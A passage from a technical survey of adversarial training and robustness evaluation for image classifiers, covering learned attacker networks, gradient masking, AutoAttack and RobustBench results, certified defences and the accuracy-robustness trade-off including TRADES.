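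Wang and Yu's five attacker updates per batch therefore used up much of the saving in computation on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, they found that more attacker updates made the classifier more robust, and used 25 for each classifier update, compared with ten steps in their PGD training. Jiang and colleagues needed one or two classifier gradients for each attack, and reported that their method was both faster and more robust than PGD training.

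The extra updates were necessary because the classifier tended to overpower the attacker. Wang and Yu found that training could settle at a point where no small change to the attacker's weights seemed to help, although a longer run of updates would have produced a stronger attack. A classifier update may also lower the loss but leave it rising steeply with the attacker's weights, so the attacker's next update undoes the gain and the two networks oscillate. To prevent this, Wang and Yu added a penalty on that steepness to the classifier's loss.

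Two models trained against each other may never settle on a solution, as a game with one number per player shows. Suppose the loss is u × v, the classifier changes u to lower it, and the attacker changes v to raise it. The balanced solution is zero for both. If u starts at 1, v starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, updating both numbers at the same time makes them spiral outwards, and after 100 updates they are about 64% further from the solution than at the start. Updating them in turn makes them circle the solution without approaching it. A strong enough penalty on the size of each player's own number makes the spiral turn inwards.

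Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, proved that training converges in a class of games with this structure. Each player is a two-layer network, and the loss has a strongly convex term for each network's output and a term that multiplies the two outputs together. If the networks are wide enough, start from suitable random weights and update in turn, then with high probability they come as close as desired to a balanced solution. The researchers believe this is the first such guarantee for games between two-layer networks.

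The guarantee does not apply to the networks in these experiments. The required width grows with the cube of the number of training examples, divided by the number of inputs. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is about 40 billion units per hidden layer, ignoring constant factors. The proof also assumes smooth units, but image classifiers usually use ReLU units. Finally, the proof covers networks whose outputs are multiplied together, whereas an attacker's output becomes part of the classifier's input, which is a more complicated link. The evidence that two-network adversarial training settles at a useful solution is therefore experimental.

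### How robust the classifiers are

Lee, Han and Lee studied the joint training of a generative attacker and a classifier in *Generative Adversarial Trainer* (2017), before Wang and Yu, who mistakenly wrote that, to their knowledge, they were the first to do so. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (Baytaş and Deb, 2021) describes the 2017 method as replacing the sign function of FGSM with a network that takes the gradient of the loss and outputs a change to the image. A penalty on the ℓ2 norm keeps the change small. The classifier then trains on a mixture of original and altered images, with the loss that Goodfellow and colleagues had used for FGSM.

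Wang and Yu objected that the two networks in this work optimise related but different objectives. However, *Machine vs Machine* (2017) had already described a minimax defence in which the classifier and the attack network share one loss.

On CIFAR-10, Wang and Yu's classifier appeared to gain robustness with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. The budget was 8/256, and the test attack was PGD with ten steps. Standard training gave 91.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 1.3% under attack, PGD training gave 75.3% and 41.2%, and training against the attacker network gave 91.1% and 44.3%. Wang and Yu write that PGD training had the best accuracy under PGD, which contradicts these figures. On MNIST, PGD training did have higher accuracy under attack, with 92.9% compared with 87.1% for training against the attacker network.

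Baytaş and Deb's attacker turns 640 random numbers into a pattern without receiving the image or its label. Unusually, its updates increase the optimal transport distance between the classifier's internal representations of a batch of original images and those of the altered images. This distance is the least total movement needed to carry one set of representations onto the other. The classifier's updates reduce both this distance and the usual loss on the altered images.

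The distance penalty contributed more to the result than the attacker did. Removing it from the classifier's loss cut accuracy under 20 steps of PGD from 57.5% to 24.6% on CIFAR-10, and from 60.5% to 6.7% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. This agrees with the inequality, which implies that training against an attacker with only random inputs gives weak protection on its own.

Baytaş and Deb also collected results for other learned attackers. One of them, from Jang and colleagues' *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks* (2019), receives random numbers together with the image and its gradient. The following CIFAR-10 accuracies are for PGD attacks of 10, 20 and 100 steps and a 100-step Carlini-Wagner attack, which replaces the cross-entropy loss with a different one. A dash means that no result was available:

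| Training | Unaltered | PGD, 10 | PGD, 20 | PGD, 100 | Carlini-Wagner, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.3% | 47.3% | 45.9% | 45.3% | 46.5% |
| Wang and Yu | 91.1% | 44.3% | – | – | – |
| Jiang and colleagues | 85.4% | – | 54.3% | 52.1% | 57.1% |
| Jang and colleagues | 78.9% | 39.7% | – | 38.4% | 37.8% |
| Baytaş and Deb | 94.2% | 65.2% | 57.5% | 48.6% | 27.5% |

The researchers used different networks and training settings, so the changes along each row are more informative than strict comparisons between rows. For the PGD-trained classifier, ten times as many PGD steps lowered accuracy by only two percentage points, and the Carlini-Wagner attack did no better, so these attacks had probably found nearly all the adversarial examples they could. For Baytaş and Deb's classifier, the extra steps lowered accuracy by almost 17 points, and the Carlini-Wagner attack lowered it by another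 21. This classifier looked the most robust after ten steps but was the least robust under the last attack. Such a decline can be a sign of gradient masking, in which misleading gradients make adversarial examples harder to find without removing them.

The pattern was less severe on the other two collections. On CIFAR-100, Baytaş and Deb's classifier kept 38.3% accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack, compared with 22.9% for PGD training, and on SVHN the figures were 46.3% and 41.6%. But PGD training did better on all three collections against AdvGAN, a learned attacker that they trained from scratch against each finished classifier. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AdvGAN was 85.0% with PGD training and 72.4% with training against Baytaş and Deb's own attacker network.

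Jiang and colleagues provide the best evidence in favour of a learned attacker. Their classifier's accuracy hardly declined between 20 and 100 attack steps and was about seven points higher than with PGD training. Their attackers could use the classifier's gradient for each image, which gave them some of PGD's ability to adapt. But Jang and colleagues also supplied the gradient, and their classifier did worse than PGD training on both altered and unaltered images.

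None of these figures comes from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that was available to Baytaş and Deb but not to Wang and Yu in 2019. Wang and Yu's 44.3% needs the most caution because it comes from a ten-step attack, and ten steps made Baytaş and Deb's classifier look much more robust than it was.

### Letting a network choose the attack's settings

A second network can also control PGD instead of replacing it. PGD training normally uses the same budget, step size and number of steps for every image. *LAS-AT* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trains a strategy network to choose these three settings for each image. The network takes an image and outputs a probability for each available value of each setting. The training program samples a combination from these probabilities, PGD attacks the image with those settings, and the classifier trains on the result.

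A strong attack is not always the most useful one for training, so the strategy network's objective rewards attack settings for three things. The first is a high classifier loss on the altered image, as in the other two-network games. For the other two, the program makes a trial update to the classifier with that image, then measures how well the updated classifier resists an ordinary ten-step PGD attack and how well it labels the original image.

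The number of attack steps must be a whole number, so the score has no gradient with respect to it. Jia and colleagues therefore used REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that tries random choices and makes those with high scores more likely. They expected both weak and strong attacks to succeed early in training, and the network to move towards stronger ones as the classifier became more robust. Earlier methods raised the attack's strength on a hand-designed schedule, with the same settings for all images at each stage.

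This design avoids most of the limits of a single attacker network because PGD still runs a new search for each image. But it no longer reduces computation, since scoring a choice requires a trial update and another PGD attack besides the one used for training. Jia and colleagues reported better robustness on three image datasets, and their method can be combined with other changes to PGD training.

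### Attacks from fixed models

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* avoids the instability of two-network games because the other models that supply its attacks never change. It was a response to the failure of FGSM training. A classifier that trains on its own FGSM examples can lower its loss by making its gradients near the training images very small or misleading, so that FGSM finds only weak attacks. The classifier can't change another model's gradients this way. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) credits this separation with overcoming overfitting to FGSM, but adds that training takes longer to converge.

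Tramèr and colleagues argued that attacks on other models approximate the inner maximum because adversarial examples transfer between models. This approximation is another lower bound, and training does not tighten it as the classifier improves. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* notes that the R+FGSM attack still gets past the defence. R+FGSM moves the image by a small random amount, away from the region where the gradients may be misleading, and then takes an FGSM step.

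PGD lowered accuracy far more in Wang and Yu's experiments. They used a simpler version of the original method, training classifiers on a fixed set of FGSM and PGD examples made against a single undefended model. The classifiers' accuracy under white-box PGD was 0.0% on MNIST, 2.7% on SVHN and 11.4% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, even white-box FGSM reduced it to 2.5%. The linear classifier in the previous section failed in the same way when it was trained on stored attacks.

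Tramèr and colleagues focused mainly on black-box attacks, and the simple version worked very well against some of them. When Wang and Yu made PGD examples against another CIFAR-10 classifier with standard training, the ensemble-trained classifier labelled 85.2% of them correctly, compared with 79.5% for the classifier trained against an attacker network and 74.2% for the PGD-trained one. But when the examples came from a PGD-trained substitute, the ensemble-trained classifier's accuracy fell to 67.4%, below the 74.0% of the classifier trained against an attacker network. A black-box attacker can choose the substitute, so the 85.2% holds only if the attacker picks one that resembles the model used in training.

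## How is robustness measured, and how much does adversarial training give?

Measured robustness depends on the attack, as Wang and Yu's results with different substitute models showed. An attack can fail to find an adversarial example that exists, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Researchers now reduce this uncertainty by running several strong attacks on the same classifier. In such tests, an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier gets almost every image wrong at a budget of 8/255, and the best adversarially trained ones get about three quarters right.

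### Upper and lower bounds

True robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every permitted change. It lies between two quantities that researchers can compute:

proven accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Proven accuracy counts only the images for which a mathematical proof rules out any harmful change. True robust accuracy lies between proven accuracy and accuracy under attack, but nobody computes it directly. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that the problem is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as networks grow.

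Several attacks together give a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy than any one of them. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on 40 of 100 images, another fools it on 35, and 25 images fool it under both. Accuracy is 60% under the first attack and 65% under the second, but at least one attack succeeds on 50 images, so robust accuracy is at most 50%. The average of the two accuracies, 62.5%, would be meaningless because an attacker needs only one method that works. Croce and colleagues repeat this criticism of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark that reported averages.

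If many different attacks reach nearly the same figure, the bound is probably close to the true robust accuracy. Researchers have attacked Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier more than almost any other. In 2021, the best attack lowered its accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points more than the second best and 0.07 points more than the third. Croce and colleagues warn, however, that some attacks may by then have overfitted to this classifier, and recommend testing new attacks on many models.

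### Gradient masking

The most misleading failures come from gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the classifier's gradients do not lead to them. A defence can cause this by accident. Suppose a program rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing the image to the network. A value of 100 becomes 96. A tiny change still gives 96, so the slope of the loss is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But if the attacker raises the value by 8, the maximum allowed, it becomes 108 and rounds to 112. The network's input changes by 16, twice the budget. At this value the rounding has made the worst case worse, but a gradient attack would fail and the defence would appear to work.

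An attacker who knows about the rounding can get past it with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which computes the network's output with the rounding in place but calculates the gradient as if the rounding left every value unchanged. If the network adds random noise as a defence, each gradient points in a somewhat different direction, so the attacker averages the gradients over many random draws. This is called expectation over transformation (EoT).

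In the 2018 paper *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which introduced BPDA, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations whose developers claimed robustness to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. Their new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, under the threat models the developers had chosen. The other two used adversarial training, and one of them was Mądry and colleagues' method, whose reported robustness held up.

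Adversarial training doesn't prevent every form of gradient masking, as the failure of FGSM training showed. Masking is much harder to achieve against an attack that starts at a random point and recomputes the gradient at every step.

Some test results are signs of gradient masking. A white-box attack has more information than a black-box one, so if it succeeds less often, it is probably failing for technical reasons. An attack allowed to replace the entire image should always succeed, so if it doesn't, its search is failing.

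### AutoAttack

Even without masking, a badly chosen step size or too few steps can make a classifier look robust. Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 as a standard test with no settings to tune. It runs four attacks in sequence, trying each one only on images that the earlier attacks failed to turn into adversarial examples. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four fail.

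| Attack | How it searches | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | PGD on the usual loss, with step sizes that adjust automatically | Errors that PGD misses with a poor step size |
| Targeted APGD with a DLR loss | PGD towards particular wrong labels, on a loss that ignores the scale of the scores | Errors hidden by extreme confidence |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that gives a particular wrong label | Errors close to the original image that raising the loss may miss |
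| Square Attack | Changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help, using only the network's outputs | Errors hidden by masked gradients |

The second attack is needed because cross-entropy can stop working when a classifier is very confident. Suppose a network's scores for three labels are 3, 1 and 0.5, and the first label is correct. The correct label has a probability of 82%, and the gradient is useful. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the predicted label of any image, so it cannot make the network more robust. But the probability of the second label falls to about e^(−200), which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the computed loss and its gradient are exactly zero.

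The difference of logits ratio (DLR) avoids this problem. In its basic form, the attack tries to lower the following ratio:

(score of the correct label − highest score of a wrong label) / (highest score − third-highest score)

A negative ratio means the network gives a wrong label. In the example, the ratio is 2 / 2.5 = 0.8, and it stays at 0.8 when all the scores are multiplied by 100. The targeted version replaces the highest wrong score with the score of the label the attacker has chosen. Aiming at particular labels can matter even without extreme scores, as Al-Najjar and Jelasity found when their tests produced gaps of three to five percentage points.

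AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original publications reported for almost every classifier that Croce and colleagues tested, and for some defences the difference was large.

### The leaderboard and its limits

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its maintainers run the test themselves instead of relying on the developers' figures. The standard ℓ∞ budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. A separate CIFAR-10 ranking uses an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

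The maintainers accept only classifiers on which a standard attack is likely to work. The gradient with respect to the image must generally not be zero, which excludes defences that round their inputs. The classifier must give the same output every time for the same image. It also must not run an optimisation of its own while classifying, because calculating gradients through that process is very difficult or takes a lot of computation. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may bias the leaderboard, but they preferred reliable figures to a wider choice of defences.

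AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of a classifier that meets all three conditions. Xiao and colleagues reported 52.4% robust accuracy for one such model. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, and Square Attack, the only one of its four attacks that uses no gradients, accounted for more than ten points of the drop. This was a sign of masking, so Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks finish.

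The 30 restarts are a simple example of an adaptive attack, which is designed or adjusted for a particular defence. Adaptive attacks take time and skill. Croce and colleagues cite Tramèr and colleagues' finding that better adaptive attacks broke many defences whose developers had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks of their own. RobustBench's maintainers therefore regard AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary. They invite other researchers to attack the listed models, and a second column shows the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained.

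That column changed the CIFAR-100 ranking. MeanSparse adds an operation that suppresses small deviations of an adversarially trained network's internal signals from their averages. According to RobustBench, adding it to one network raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 42.67% to 44.78%. An attack that used BPDA to get past the operation then lowered accuracy to 42.25%, slightly below the best known figure of 42.66% for the original network.

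### The level reached

The most recent count comes from Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, who collected the AutoAttack results of all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench in July 2026:

| Images and budget | Models | Mean robust accuracy | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 53.44% | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 76.36% | 87.28% | 95.51% |
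| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 32.12% | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 46.69% | 62.12% | 78.80% |

Without a defence, robust accuracy is close to zero. RobustBench's ℓ2 ranking for CIFAR-10 lists a network with standard training at 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) found that AutoAttack also succeeded on every image against an undefended CIFAR-10 network at the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

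Under attack, the best CIFAR-10 model for the ℓ∞ budget still fails on about one in five of the images that it labels correctly without an attack. The proportion is similar for the best ImageNet model, although the attacker there has only half the budget. The means are lower partly because they include old models and models with other aims, such as small size or fast training. Averages also hide differences between classes. Croce and colleagues found that classes with high clean accuracy generally had high robust accuracy too, but that ℓ∞ attacks reduced accuracy on deer by an unusually large amount. More robust networks generally had smaller differences in robust accuracy between classes.

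All four of the best models in Bunzel's table use MeanSparse. The 75.28% for CIFAR-10 is an AutoAttack result and may therefore be too high, as the 44.78% for CIFAR-100 was. A more cautious figure for the state of the art is about 74%, based on the 74.1% that Wang (2026) measured in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* for a CIFAR-10 network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024 without MeanSparse.

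The highest CIFAR-10 figures at a budget of 8/255 have risen as follows:

| Date | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 45.8% | 87.3% | PGD, 20 steps |
| October 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | AutoAttack and a further targeted attack |
| March 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | AutoAttack and a further targeted attack |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | AutoAttack |
| 2024 | 75.28% | 93.6% | AutoAttack |

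The first result is from 2017 work by Mądry and colleagues, presented at a conference in 2018. AutoAttack is a stronger test than 20 steps of PGD, so the table probably understates the progress since then. The 2021 model was still first on the leaderboard that June, according to *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021), and the 2023 result appears in a copy of the leaderboard on Nicholas Carlini's website. Croce and colleagues noted in 2021 that the leading models all still used variants of PGD training. The improvements came from additions to the method, including extra training images, which were synthetic in 2023.

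Bunzel found no model on RobustBench newer than 2024. The project's code had also gone five months without a change when Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, checked it at the end of August 2025. More recent claims therefore depend on the developers' own tests.

In June 2026, Wang claimed 76.4% for a version of Bartoldson and colleagues' network with a new last layer, which compares an image's features with typical features of each class. These typical features depend partly on the network's initial predictions for the other images in the same batch. A small change can abruptly switch a prediction, which makes gradients unreliable, and Wang found that the apparent robustness of an early version came only from gradient masking. For the final test, Wang therefore attacked two smoother substitutes, tried the resulting adversarial examples on the real model, and then ran Square Attack.

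This is a more careful test than AutoAttack alone would have been, but it may favour the modified network. One of the substitutes was the original network, so the attacks on the original used its own gradients, while the attacks on the modified network used those of substitutes. The claimed gain is only 2.3 points, and a better adaptive attack could remove it.

In September 2026, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues reported 76.63% without any adversarial training in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. Their network contains units that behave like coupled oscillators, and it first learns from unlabelled images by predicting one altered view of an image from another. The oscillators start in random states, so the network doesn't qualify for RobustBench. The researchers instead tested it with a version of AutoAttack for random defences, using EoT over 20 draws.

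Other tests by Habibi and colleagues show that 76.63% is too high. PGD with 100 steps lowered accuracy to 76.10%, and PGD examples made against an ordinary ResNet-50 lowered it to 70.59%, so true robust accuracy can be no higher than that. They argue against gradient masking because Square Attack, a black-box attack, left accuracy at 81.81%, well above the white-box result. But the ResNet-50 attack also used no information about their network, and it lowered accuracy more than the white-box attacks did, which is a typical sign of masking. They acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the figure further.

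### Is this a good guide to practical security?

Lorenz and colleagues argue that RobustBench's usual test says little about real systems, because a simple detector can recognise AutoAttack's images. Their detector uses a Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into coarse and fine patterns and measures the strength of each. A standard classification method then learns to distinguish attacked images from ordinary ones. The researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its images that the detector missed:

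success under detection = success without detection × share missed

AutoAttack fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network on every image, but one version of the detector caught all the attacked images, so the attack's success rate under detection was 0%. The rates for DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which look for the smallest change that causes an error, were 53.3% and 42.7%. Even with a smaller budget, AutoAttack remained at a disadvantage. It was also easier to detect on larger images. The detector missed 11.0% of its ImageNet pictures at 32 × 32 pixels and 4.3% at 64 × 64, but about half of DeepFool's at both sizes. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the test is unrealistically strong and that CIFAR-10 results may not carry over to larger images. A 2024 revision of *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* adds that human observers can also spot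 the attacked images.

These results concern an attacker who ignores the detector. AutoAttack's changes only have to stay within the budget; they need not be small or hard to detect. Lorenz and colleagues did not test an attack designed to fool the network and the detector together, and they trained the detector on examples of the same attack it later had to recognise. Its published scores imply about 23 false alarms on ordinary images for every 300 attacked images it caught, which could be a serious problem in a system that is rarely attacked. Finally, fooling an adversarially trained network takes larger changes than the very small ones that fool an undefended network, and larger changes might be easier to detect.

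Croce and colleagues, who maintain RobustBench, make a more limited claim for their test than the one Lorenz and colleagues criticise. They wrote that a good result does not guarantee safety in real use, because small ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes may not represent the attacks that a system will face, and they describe resistance to such changes as necessary but not sufficient. They aim to find out which training methods work best under fixed rules, and for that purpose an attack should be as strong as the rules allow, whether or not a detector would notice it. This answers the complaint about AutoAttack's strength but not the one about small images, although RobustBench also has an ImageNet ranking.

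### Certified defences

Certified defences don't rely on attacks to measure robustness, but prove that no permitted change can alter the label. If the proof is correct, no future attack within the threat model can lower the certified figure, whereas a single new attack erased MeanSparse's gain on CIFAR-100.

Robustness is easy to prove for a linear classifier. In the earlier example, the margin was 0.2 and the absolute weights added up to 10. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε can lower the margin by at most 10ε, so no attack with ε below 0.02 can change the label.

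The worst case is harder to calculate for deep networks. One approach calculates the range of values each unit could take under the permitted changes, layer by layer. The ranges soon become too wide because the calculation ignores how units' values depend on each other. Suppose two units always have the same value, somewhere between 0.7 and 1.3, and the margin is the first minus the second plus 0.2. The true margin is always 0.2. But the range calculation allows the first unit to be 0.7 while the second is 1.3, so it gives a lowest margin of −0.4 and cannot rule out a misclassification. Croce and colleagues note that certified methods often greatly underestimate robustness, especially if certification was not part of training. Methods that compute the exact worst case avoid this error but do not scale to large networks.

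Randomised smoothing works with networks of any size because it uses only their outputs. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the label that the network gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that this label cannot change as long as the attacker's change has an ℓ2 norm below

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label. Φ⁻¹(p) converts p into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. If σ is 0.25 and p is 99%, the label is safe against changes of up to 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58, which exceeds the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5.

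Such a guarantee is much harder to obtain for the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by that amount makes a change with an ℓ2 norm of 1.74. With σ at 0.5, half the full range of a colour value, the guarantee covers this only if p is at least 99.975%. To establish that with 99.9% confidence, the network would have to give the same label to about 27,000 noisy copies of one image. It would also have to recognise small photographs under very heavy noise, so many images it could otherwise classify would get no guarantee. With less noise, the images would be easier to recognise, but p would have to be even closer to 100%.

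Croce and colleagues rank models by accuracy under attack because this upper bound on robust accuracy is usually much closer to the true value than a certified lower bound is.

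## How much ordinary accuracy is lost, and must it be?

Adversarially trained classifiers usually label fewer unaltered images correctly than standard classifiers do. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the average loss is about eight percentage points, and the best recent models lose less. Some loss is unavoidable for some artificial data, but researchers disagree about whether this is also true for photographs.

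### The size of the gap

RobustBench lists each model's clean accuracy but not what the same network achieves after standard training. Bunzel added that comparison for 184 of the 186 adversarially trained models. For 90 of them, there was a published accuracy for exactly the same architecture (a direct match). The other 94 have a proxy match, which uses the accuracy of a related architecture. The table gives the mean differences in clean accuracy, in percentage points:

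| Images and budget | All matches | Direct matches only | Number of direct matches | Against the best standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | −7.59 | −7.92 | 41 | −12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | −3.50 | −4.04 | 9 | −7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | −17.47 | −13.96 | 10 | −29.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | −8.52 | −8.52 | 30 | −17.88 |

The figure of −17.47 for CIFAR-100 probably overstates the loss. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has a clean accuracy of 75.13% and a listed gap of 20.21 points, which implies that its standard counterpart reaches 95.34%. But 95.34% is the accuracy of the proxy network, WideResNet-40-8, on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. Another related network, WideResNet-28-10, reaches 80.75% on CIFAR-100, and using it as the baseline would reduce the gap to 5.6 points. The mean of the direct matches avoids this apparent mistake, though it comes from only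 ten models.

On CIFAR-10, the proxies may make the accuracy loss look slightly too small. WideResNet-40-8 stands in for the much larger WideResNet-70-16, but it is less accurate than even WideResNet-28-10, which reaches 96.0%. One ℓ2 model appears to beat its standard counterpart by 0.40 points, but that counterpart is a proxy, and all the directly matched ℓ2 models are at least 0.84 points less accurate than their counterparts. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models for the ℓ∞ budget were also trained on additional data, which can hide part of the loss.

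The last column reflects more than the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the best standard models also have different architectures and often learned from outside data. Bunzel tried to exclude models trained on outside data from a separate "no extra data" comparison, but the best ImageNet accuracy there is still 91.0%, from CoCa, which was trained on enormous outside collections of labelled and captioned images. The filter evidently missed CoCa, so comparing matched architectures is a better guide to how much accuracy adversarial training loses.

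An experiment with a single network gives a similar result. Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network was 7.9 points less accurate on ordinary images after PGD training than after standard training, and it made more than twice as many errors.

Whether adversarial training is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often attacks occur. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues point out in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that a self-driving car will mostly see ordinary street signs. If all errors are equally serious, Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network is better than the standard one only when more than about 16% of images are attacked with 20-step PGD, because below that it makes more errors. For the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, the threshold is about 7%, even compared with a standard model that has 99.5% clean accuracy and fails under every attack.

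### An example in which the loss is unavoidable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a classification problem in which no method can avoid the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each weak feature is the label multiplied by a small number, such as 3/√d, plus random noise with standard deviation 1.

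With 10,000 weak features, this small number is 0.03, and a single weak feature has the correct sign only 51.2% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, which puts the mean three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that uses the average is right 99.87% of the time.

Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by 6/√d, or 0.06. He moves each weak feature towards the wrong label, so their mean goes from 0.03 to −0.03, and the same classifier is right only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, and a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign, so a classifier that uses only this feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

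No other way of combining the features gives both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy is wrong on only 1% of inputs. The strong feature is wrong on 5%, so the classifier must follow the weak features instead in at least four fifths of those cases. But an attacked input whose strong feature is correct looks exactly like one of those cases from the other class, so the classifier follows the weak features there too and is wrong at least four fifths of the time. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%.

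In general, if the clean error is δ and the strong feature is correct with probability p, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

With p at 95%, robust accuracy can be at most 19 times the clean error. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 95% can have up to 95%. Giving up the last four points of clean accuracy therefore allows a very large gain in robustness.

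Tsipras and colleagues also proved that when the weak features are slightly stronger, standard training of a linear classifier gives over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. In the same setting, adversarial training finds the solution that relies on the strong feature, much as it reduced the weights of pixels whose signal was smaller than the budget in the earlier linear example. More training data would not help, because the conflict between clean and robust accuracy is a property of the problem.

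The important assumption is that no robust feature, or combination of them, identifies the correct label in the remaining 5% of cases. This seems wrong for photographs, since people can still label the altered images. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use subtle patterns that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, today's networks may get some of their accuracy from such patterns and would lose it without them.

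### Choosing a balance with TRADES

Developers can choose how much clean accuracy to give up. The standard tool for this is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They began by dividing the errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of images the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attack to succeed. For Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network, natural error is 12.7% and boundary error is 41.5%, which add up to a robust error of 54.2%.

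The TRADES loss has a term for each part:

min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in S of L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

Here f(x) is the list of probabilities the classifier gives for an image x. The first term is the ordinary loss on the original image. The second compares the prediction for the altered image with the prediction for the original, not with the correct label. The weight β sets how important it is to keep the prediction stable under attack.

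The attack in the second term is a version of PGD that searches for the perturbation that changes the prediction most. It cannot start at the original image, where the two predictions are identical and the gradient is zero, so Zhang and colleagues first add a tiny amount of random noise.

To see the effect of β, suppose there are two classes and classifier A gives the correct label a probability of 80% on the original image and 40% under attack, while classifier B gives it 60% and 55%. The first term is 0.22 for A and 0.51 for B, and the cross-entropy between the two predictions is 0.84 for A and 0.68 for B. With β at 1, A has the lower total, at 1.06 to B's 1.19. With β at 6, B has the lower total, at 4.58 to A's 5.23. A large β therefore favours the classifier that is less confident on the original image but stays correct under attack.

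Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different weights and a budget of 0.031, almost exactly 8/255, then attacked it with 20 steps of PGD:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β increases, each point of robust accuracy gained comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Increasing β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2, but increasing it from 2 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 3.5 points and raises robust accuracy by only 2.4. On MNIST, with perturbations limited to 0.1, increasing β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, probably because the digits are easy to classify.

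These results come from one method and do not show the limit of what is possible. With a larger network and β at 1, TRADES beat PGD training on both clean accuracy (88.64% against 87.30%) and robust accuracy (49.14% against 47.04%). Later tests with AutoAttack were less favourable to TRADES. When Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained several baselines for *Robust Alignment*, TRADES had 0.9 points more robust accuracy than PGD training on a ResNet-18, but 3.3 points less clean accuracy.

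### Are the classes far enough apart?

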